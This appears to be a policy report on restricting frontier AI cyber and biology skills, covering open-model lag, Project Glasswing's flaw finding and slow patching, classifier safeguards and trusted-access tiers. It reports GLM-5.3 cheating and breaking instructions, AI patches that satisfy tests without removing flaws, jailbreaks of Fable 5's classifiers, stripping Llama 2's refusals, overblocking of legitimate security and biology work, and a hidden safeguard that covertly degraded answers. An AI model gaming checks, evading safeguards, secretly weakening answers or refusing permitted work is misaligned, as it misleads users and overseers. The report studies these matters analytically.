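General indices can be a poor guide to a model's ability in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. Yet in a joint British and American test in July, it scored 32.2% overall on hacking, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A developer can close such a gap quickly once it trains for the skill, as Z.ai did, so a long lag in one field may not last.

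The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Models can also inflate their own scores by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 carry out multistage attacks, but also saw it break its instructions in separate tests.

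The starting date may matter most when judging a restriction. Raschka counts from the first closed model on public sale, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI's 4.5-month figure for Kimi counts from the release of Mythos 5 in June, although Mythos Preview had shown nearly the same ability in April. Both methods correctly measure the gap between two releases, but they leave out the months a restriction adds, when a developer has the capability and withholds it.

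### Copying and theft

Distillation is quicker than independent research because the weaker model learns from the stronger model's worked answers. It requires access to those answers, so withholding a model also protects it from being copied. Only about fifty organisations, all bound by contract, could have collected answers from Mythos Preview in April. This protection weakens as a developer admits more users or sells a related model, which is why Anthropic tried in June to detect distillation of Fable 5.

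Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign companies of unauthorised distillation campaigns, but said the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they do well on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the hacking skills of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If Lebovic is right, a distilled model can surpass the original in a particular skill, so a developer that relies on distillation need not stay behind permanently.

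GLM-5.3 drew on more than distillation. According to Axios, Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) also links the model's gains to new post-training, the training that follows a model's general learning from text. In about two months, the score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a browser component, more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A developer that can improve a model this fast through practice needs other models' answers less, so measures against distillation would slow it less.

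Theft could end the scarcity even sooner. Someone who steals the weights has the model for good, while someone who steals a password to a hosted model can use it only until the host notices. For Mythos Preview, only unauthorised access is established. Just Security reported that at least one group gained it through a vendor, which does not show that the group copied the weights or attacked anyone.

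Each additional partner gives intruders another way in. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder reach the model. The chance of at least one intrusion in a year is then 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after June. Adding defenders can therefore also shorten the lead time.

### Weaker models with better tools

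Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview's skills had ever been scarce. AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find security flaws, claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate those skills. If so, many defenders and attackers could have searched for such flaws without anyone's permission.

AISLE's test used code already known to contain a flaw. Critics replied that pointing a model at the flaw makes the task much easier, because most of the work in a real search is deciding where to look and which alarms to believe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and one of them is flawed. A small model that always recognises the flawed function but also flags 5% of the sound ones would raise about 500 alarms, and a person would have to check them all to find the real flaw. The CyberGym researchers faced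 this problem. According to noze, their models produced 759 crashes, and checking these by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

The critics' point weakens AISLE's claim but doesn't refute it, since Epoch also found that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch also noted that the surge in reported flaws after April could be partly due to the money that Anthropic and its partners spent on searching. In Epoch's view, the model was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. Its advantage in turning a flaw into a working attack was much larger.

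The restriction therefore probably kept less from outsiders than April's headlines suggested. Outsiders could already find many flaws if they had the patience to sort through the results, but they mostly lacked a cheap way to turn those flaws into attacks.

Better tools can narrow that gap as well. In June AISLE claimed that its system, which combines models with software that directs their work, was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISLE sells such a system, so its claim needs an outside check. AISI's tests suggest a more general reason to expect such gains, since models got further into the simulated network the more tokens they could use, right up to the limit. An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by paying for longer runs, especially if the model is cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length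 run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Chips are the most obvious constraint, since training and running a large model both take many of them. One American executive told Axios in June that Chinese companies lacked the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Chinese developers had partly got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all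 access to chips in these data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

The rule cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded, and it does not bind American developers that publish their own. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights altogether, the general lag would at first grow from about three months to about six, and then depend on what American companies released.

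Developers of open-weight models can also slow the spread of a capability. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so the cut did not keep that level of skill from the public. Closed developers may have a more lasting advantage in user feedback, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes as a possible way for them to pull ahead. A developer that restricts a model to a few hundred organisations gives up some of that feedback.

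Other trends point to a shorter lag. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up about eleven months after September 2026. Progress may not be that smooth, since Mozilla also describes the gap as one that "resets every release cycle". Open models came close around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, then fell further behind again.

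Even if open-weight models stayed a constant time behind closed ones, each new generation of them would be more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models have already solved the network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve, and they did so in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

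## Whether defenders use the time that a restriction buys

Mythos Preview's hacking skills stayed scarce for roughly five to seven months. That delay does not by itself protect a hospital that is still running the same flawed software when it ends. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to make use of the time. The case for the project depends on the chosen defenders finding the flaws that attackers would later find, software makers fixing them, and the people who run the software installing the fixes before attackers have equally good tools.

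### The arithmetic of a head start

A repair protects a machine only after it has passed through every stage, so the shares multiply:

fall in exposure = share of flaws found × share of those fixed × share of systems updated

Exposure here means the flaws attackers can still exploit once they have an equally capable model. Suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws, software makers fix half of those, and 70% of systems install the fixes. Exposure then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. If software makers fix only 4% of what defenders find, exposure falls by less than 2%, and even if defenders found every flaw, it would fall by only 2.8%. While repairs are this slow, a model that finds more flaws barely reduces exposure further.

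The formula treats all flaws as equally dangerous, so it understates the gain if makers fix the worst ones first. It can also overstate the gain. If a company's network has ten usable flaws and repairs remove two, an attacker can still get in through any of the other eight, although the search may take longer.

### Choosing the defenders

Policy researchers call the underlying strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's cyber skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three versions, depending on how dangerous the skills are. For low-risk skills, a developer promotes access by publishing the tool or even paying defenders to adopt it. For riskier skills, the developer manages access in tiers. A maker of operating systems might get a model with almost no safeguards, a small security firm might get one that demonstrates a flaw but will not plan an attack,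 and everyone else would get the public version. If a model would give a criminal gang the hacking abilities of a state, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few defenders, perhaps by running security tests for them without giving them direct access to the model.

Glasswing began close to denial by default. Anthropic has moved towards managed access with the three tiers it introduced in October, though its general models still block most cyber tasks, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

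The strategy ranks defenders by how much depends on them and how well they can use and protect a powerful tool. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple or Microsoft, score high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many power and water companies, matter just as much but lack the staff to use the model safely. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can find flaws that affect many others. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly keystone defenders. A power company may need engineers and training more than a model, so access alone is not enough.

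In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining a skill and widely available models catching up. During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The first model to reach a given level of skill may need a world-class computing cluster, but within a few years a laptop may be enough. Toner argues that trying to keep that skill from criminals indefinitely would therefore mean policing more and more people, and would still fail. She supports short delays, provided that people use them, and recommends forecasting dangerous skills earlier so that preparation can start sooner.

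*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued for adaptation to complement measures that change what AI systems can do. Toner's proposed preparations include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. These protect people even when a flaw remains unfixed, so the formula above does not include them. Toner concedes that the strategy could fail if progress is so fast that the buffer is too short, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

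### Finding the flaws

Defenders found flaws easily. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. The network company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By October the partners' total had passed 100,000, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put it at 129,000 or more.

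Outsiders cannot check these totals, because partners keep quiet about flaws that attackers could still use. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic partly addresses the problem of trust for the flaws it finds itself in open-source software. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a code computed from the full description. By November these hashes covered about a fifth of its findings. A hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the description has not changed, though not that the finding matters.

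Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview finds matter less than its ratings suggest. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real flaws but only 62% to be high or critical. The results were worse for curl. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's lead maintainer had worked through 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects probably get more out of such reports, but each false alarm still takes a maintainer's time.

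### Fixing them

Repairs have been much slower, at least where volunteers have to make them. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed patches that maintainers didn't announce. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

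The problem has persisted. Anthropic's latest figures (2026) cover flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found.

| Open-source findings at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

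Maintainers had thus patched 12% of what Anthropic reported. The true rate for real flaws is somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. If the fix rate in the earlier formula is 12% and the other two shares stay the same, exposure falls by about 5%.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Poireault's breakdown of the same ledger shows another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. That is a fix rate of 4%, as in the bleaker version of the example.

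The ledger almost certainly understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the ledger's 217 fixes are only part of the 629 patched flaws. Anthropic adds a flaw to the dashboard count once a fix appears, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger names a flaw and its project only when the disclosure window closes, which may be why its "fixed" label lags. The dashboard count has also grown much faster. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard in September. Two months later, the ledger showed 15 more and the dashboard 208 more.

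Neither count includes repairs that partners make to their own products. Cornelißen notes that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. This omission could be large, since the partners report several times as many flaws as Anthropic has found in open-source code. Anthropic wrote in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But Anthropic has not published how many of their 100,000 or more flaws the partners have fixed, so nobody can calculate the fix rate for Glasswing as a whole.

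Companies can patch quickly when they own the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The model was generally available, so these customers did not need to be part of Glasswing. Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen's site runs a scanning project that verifies every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The project covers only 15 programs, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, but maintainers are more likely to act on a report that comes with proof.

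Confirming that a possible flaw is real takes human work, and Anthropic does not have enough reviewers to keep up. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and that this review was the bottleneck. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then. The backlog has since grown. Between late May and early November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 3,500, while its list of possible flaws grew by about 15,000.

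Defenders can also use AI to write patches, but the patches may not work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed one route and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Simpler flaws may be easier to repair, but a bad patch can be worse than none if people believe it has removed the danger.

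Meanwhile, other people find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such rediscoveries were becoming more common. This supports one claim in the chain, because it means that defenders are finding the flaws attackers would find. It also means that a flaw waiting in a queue is less likely to stay secret.

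Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days before publishing serious flaws and 45 days before publishing others, instead of 90. It is also giving maintainers a final 30 days to deal with serious flaws already past the old deadline. Publication lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on maintainers, but if no patch is ready, it gives attackers the same information.

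### Installing the fixes

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how widely people have installed the patches. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the rating agency Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to write a patch, though that average can only cover flaws that have been patched. At those speeds, a flaw reported to its maintainer in mid-May would be fixed on a typical machine around the end of August, just as Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic had sent only about 1,600 of its 5,087 reports by 22 May, so most of the others probably came too late to protect typical users before GLM-5.3's release.

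Power grids, water systems and transport networks are even slower to update, because their operators often cannot stop a machine to do so. Anthropic (2026) conceded when it introduced a support programme for these operators in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

The number of patches is becoming a problem for the people who install them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. These figures are evidence of defenders' work, since a flaw usually enters the public record because somebody reported it. However,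 VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the 93,450 entries it had counted by 9 November, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. The real share may be higher, because flaws that partners find in their own products may not be credited to Anthropic.

### What attackers did in the autumn

Attacks rose in the same months. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had therefore risen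 more than sevenfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

A supporter of the restriction can argue that without it these attacks would have come in spring, when even fewer repairs were in place. A critic can reply that the attacks happened despite the restriction, and that a general release in April would have given thousands more defenders time to prepare. The reports are consistent with both arguments, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had made the model generally available.

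The timing slightly favours the supporter's case, since the rise began just after GLM-5.3's weights appeared. But the British centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, not as new in kind. Many of them may not have required skills like Mythos Preview's, in which case withholding the model would have made little difference to them. The centre also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, defenders could have used the summer well without any restricted model, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login or installing the updates they already had.

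Researchers could learn more by tracking individual flaws. If a Glasswing partner repaired a flaw in May and an attacker with an open-weight model tried to use it in October, the head start prevented that attack. VulnCheck has a little evidence of this kind. It knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws attributed to Anthropic, while the rate for all recorded flaws, about 1.4%, would mean six of the 442. Users may have installed the fixes in time. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were never much use to attackers. Some flaws are also so recent that attackers may not have tried them yet. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who had installed each fix and when attackers first tried the flaw.

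### Biology, where no one can ship a patch

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, but nothing similar exists for a new pathogen. The biological defences Toner suggests include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease more closely. Most of these need laws, factories or laboratories, and take years. If a country needs five years to build them, a six-month restriction gives it a tenth of the time it needs.

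Delay therefore leads to less preparation in biology than in cybersecurity, but it could still be more valuable. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people, so a few months in which fewer people could start one are valuable even if nobody prepares. Restriction also hinders defenders less in biology. A software maker needs a model about as good as the attacker's to find the same flaws, while a government can stockpile masks or screen DNA orders without access to the model. Among defenders, restriction mainly hurts scientists who could have used the model to develop drugs and vaccines.

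OpenAI gave vetted customers access to GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life sciences model. If those customers develop better medicines, society may eventually be safer. In the first months, though, the restriction could reduce risk only by hindering misuse, so its value depended on how much such a model would have helped someone with bad intentions.

Results from controlled trials are mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models or the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of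 the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much clearer effect on work done at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts who had no model on three of four tests. The obstacle in the laboratory trial was probably manual skill, which a chatbot teaches poorly. Withholding a model of that generation from untrained people would have prevented few successful attempts, because almost nobody in the laboratory trial succeeded with or without one. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and might gain more from help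 with planning, but neither trial measured that.

Both trials also tested models that are now several generations old, so the laboratory result is weak reassurance about a model released at the end of 2026. OpenAI had warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner had already taken that warning as a sign that the adaptation buffer had begun. She wanted governments to start building biological defences then, without waiting for a developer to withhold a model.

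## Blocking dangerous functions instead of excluding users

A company without access to Mythos Preview could not use it for hacking or for ordinary programming, although the ordinary programming endangered nobody. In June 2026, Anthropic tried a narrower restriction by selling Claude Fable 5 to everyone and blocking its riskiest functions. If such blocks work, the public gets most of a model's benefits while attackers gain little. Whether they are better for society than excluding users depends on how often the blocks fail and who needs the blocked functions for honest work.

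### One model in two versions

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model with different safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag dangerous-looking requests and answers. At launch, Anthropic used them on Fable 5 to screen for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

If the classifiers flag nothing, Fable 5 answers and performs as well as Mythos 5 would. If they flag a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. The user usually still gets an answer, though a less expert one. Anthropic's early data showed switches in fewer than 5% of sessions.

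The partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers, which would keep the cybersecurity blocks but remove those on biology and chemistry. Each group would get only the dangerous functions its work requires. The split has lasted through two updates. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can now apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

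### How well the blocks hold

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody tried to get round the classifiers. Outsiders tried in a programme that paid for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the people attempting them.

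Slowing attackers down helps because it gives the host more chances to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests at random. An attacker who needs one forbidden answer has to try about 100 times on average. An attack with 30 forbidden steps takes about 3,000 tries, and the host has a good chance of noticing the attacker before the last step. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the method that worked for the first step also works for the other 29.

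Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the US government order that took both Claude models offline in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, already on sale or free to download, could do everything the weakness had allowed, so by its account the weakness added almost no risk. The fix still inconveniences programmers, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

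Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is marginal risk. A developer using the scale could leave a trivial weakness unfixed and avoid the extra false alarms that blocking it would cause. But Anthropic proposed the scale just after a weakness that would probably have scored low on it, so it matters who assigns the scores.

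### Who pays for the false alarms

Attackers are rare among a popular model's users, so even an accurate classifier blocks more honest people than attackers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security-related requests come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

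Anthropic accepts such errors on purpose. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak then unlocks only requests in this margin, and the answers to those are of little use for an attack. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

Security researchers noticed the blocks at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads a research team at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking the model to write secure code set off the safeguards. These individual complaints from the first days do not establish how often such errors happened, but they are consistent with Anthropic's figure of 5%. If security and biology professionals accounted for 4% of sessions and hit a block in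 every one, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

From June until September, the safeguards hindered some of the defenders the policy was meant to favour. People outside the vetted programmes could not rely on Fable 5 to search their own code for flaws, because its classifiers treated such searches as ambiguous and blocked them. Anthropic then allowed these searches. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the updated model may look for vulnerabilities but still passes several other tasks to weaker models, including writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to expose its weaknesses). Users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for days or weeks, so anyone, including attackers, could already search for flaws using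 a capable model without a host that could block them.

Biologists lost more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a finer screen is hard to build because requests for help with medical research can look like preparation for a weapon. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ that causes the disease they want to prevent. In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests switched to Claude Opus 5 by about 85%, mostly for everyday health questions and teaching. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for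 professional biology research or drug development.

Its tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of what these scientists were missing. The model designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, a first step towards many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked when two outside organisations tested them, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15% in the field. The comparison probably overstates the loss, because blocked researchers could still use Opus 5 and specialised tools. But for a laboratory in this field, Fable 5 with its biology blocked had little advantage over the model Anthropic already sold.

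Screening also reduces users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic, including businesses', for 30 days, because some attacks can only be detected across many requests. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it. After complaints, it developed a system in which business customers store the data themselves. Until that system was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention.

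The classifiers also make it harder for outsiders to tell how good the public product is. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a test without them measures a model the public can't use, while a test with them may soon be out of date because Anthropic can retune them at any time. In one direct comparison by Anthropic, on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for much of the gap, though some of it may be chance.

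### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic told users from the start when it sent suspected distillation to a weaker model, but it hid a separate safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card passage that disclosed it. The affected requests included work on the systems that train large models and on AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations.

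Anthropic argued that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical block would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. Keeping the block secret can make it harder to evade, because a visible block shows evaders which requests to reword. But secrecy also leaves honest users unable to tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best answer. They may then build on a bad answer, whereas a visible block would have let them turn to another tool.

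Both supporters and critics of AI safety protested. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several objections. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. As a result, he argued, AI would advance as before and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about medical scientists whose work includes building AI.

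By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, but it kept the block and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Willison had also quoted Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimate doesn't measure the loss of trust, since any user who got a poor answer to a technical question now had a reason to suspect the developer.

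The visible measures against distillation have also had side effects. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic limited how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which blocked a publicly known way of copying the model's reasoning. Anthropic expects that extending the limit to existing accounts will disrupt the software of a small number of customers.

### Unlocking functions by identity

A classifier often cannot determine the purpose of a request, because a thief and the engineer who has to fix a security flaw may ask the same question about it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber adds information about the person asking. Everyone can use the general model, and people who pass a check get more of its security functions.

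OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. At the default level, GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs the affected version. At the second level, it would write the demonstration for vetted users and help them analyse malicious software and test fixes, but it still refused to run the attack against a live system. The third level was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also run the attack and was available as a preview to a smaller group doing specialised work, such as penetration testing. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

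Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about their security skills and the defensive work they plan, and may ask for proof of identity. It does not approve everyone. Even at the second level, the safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords, spreading malware and breaking into other people's systems.

Vetting users can reduce both the number of harmful requests a classifier misses and the number of harmless ones it blocks. In the earlier invented example, 100 of every 100,000 security requests came from attackers, and the classifier missed one of them while blocking 4,995 harmless requests. Suppose vetting cuts the number from attackers to one in 100,000. The host could then use a looser classifier that catches only 80% of harmful requests but blocks only 0.5% of harmless ones. It would block about 500 harmless requests instead of 4,995, and on average would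 miss 0.2 harmful ones instead of one.

The gain disappears if attackers can pass the check or take over an approved account, and they would then get more help than the public version gives. For that reason, OpenAI required individual members with access to its most permissive models to use extra account security from 1 June, and organisations to use logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). An approved tester may also attack a system without permission, so OpenAI has to monitor what members do as well as verify who they are.

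This design shuts out fewer people completely than Glasswing did in April. A security firm doesn't have to be a major software company to pass the check, and one that fails can still use the general model. But OpenAI now decides who counts as a defender and which tasks count as defence, and it collects information about people who previously needed only an account.

### Leaving the skill out of training

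Developers can't enforce any of these blocks once they publish a model's weights. The classifiers run on the host's servers, and anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2. Some open models barely refuse in the first place. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without resistance. Developers of open-weight models who want to keep a dangerous skill from the public therefore have to weaken the skill itself before release.

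Moonshot tried to block dangerous functions in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the version after Kimi K3, by removing hacking material from its training. Constantin reports the company's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the release version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a build trained with the hacking material left in solved 90.5%.

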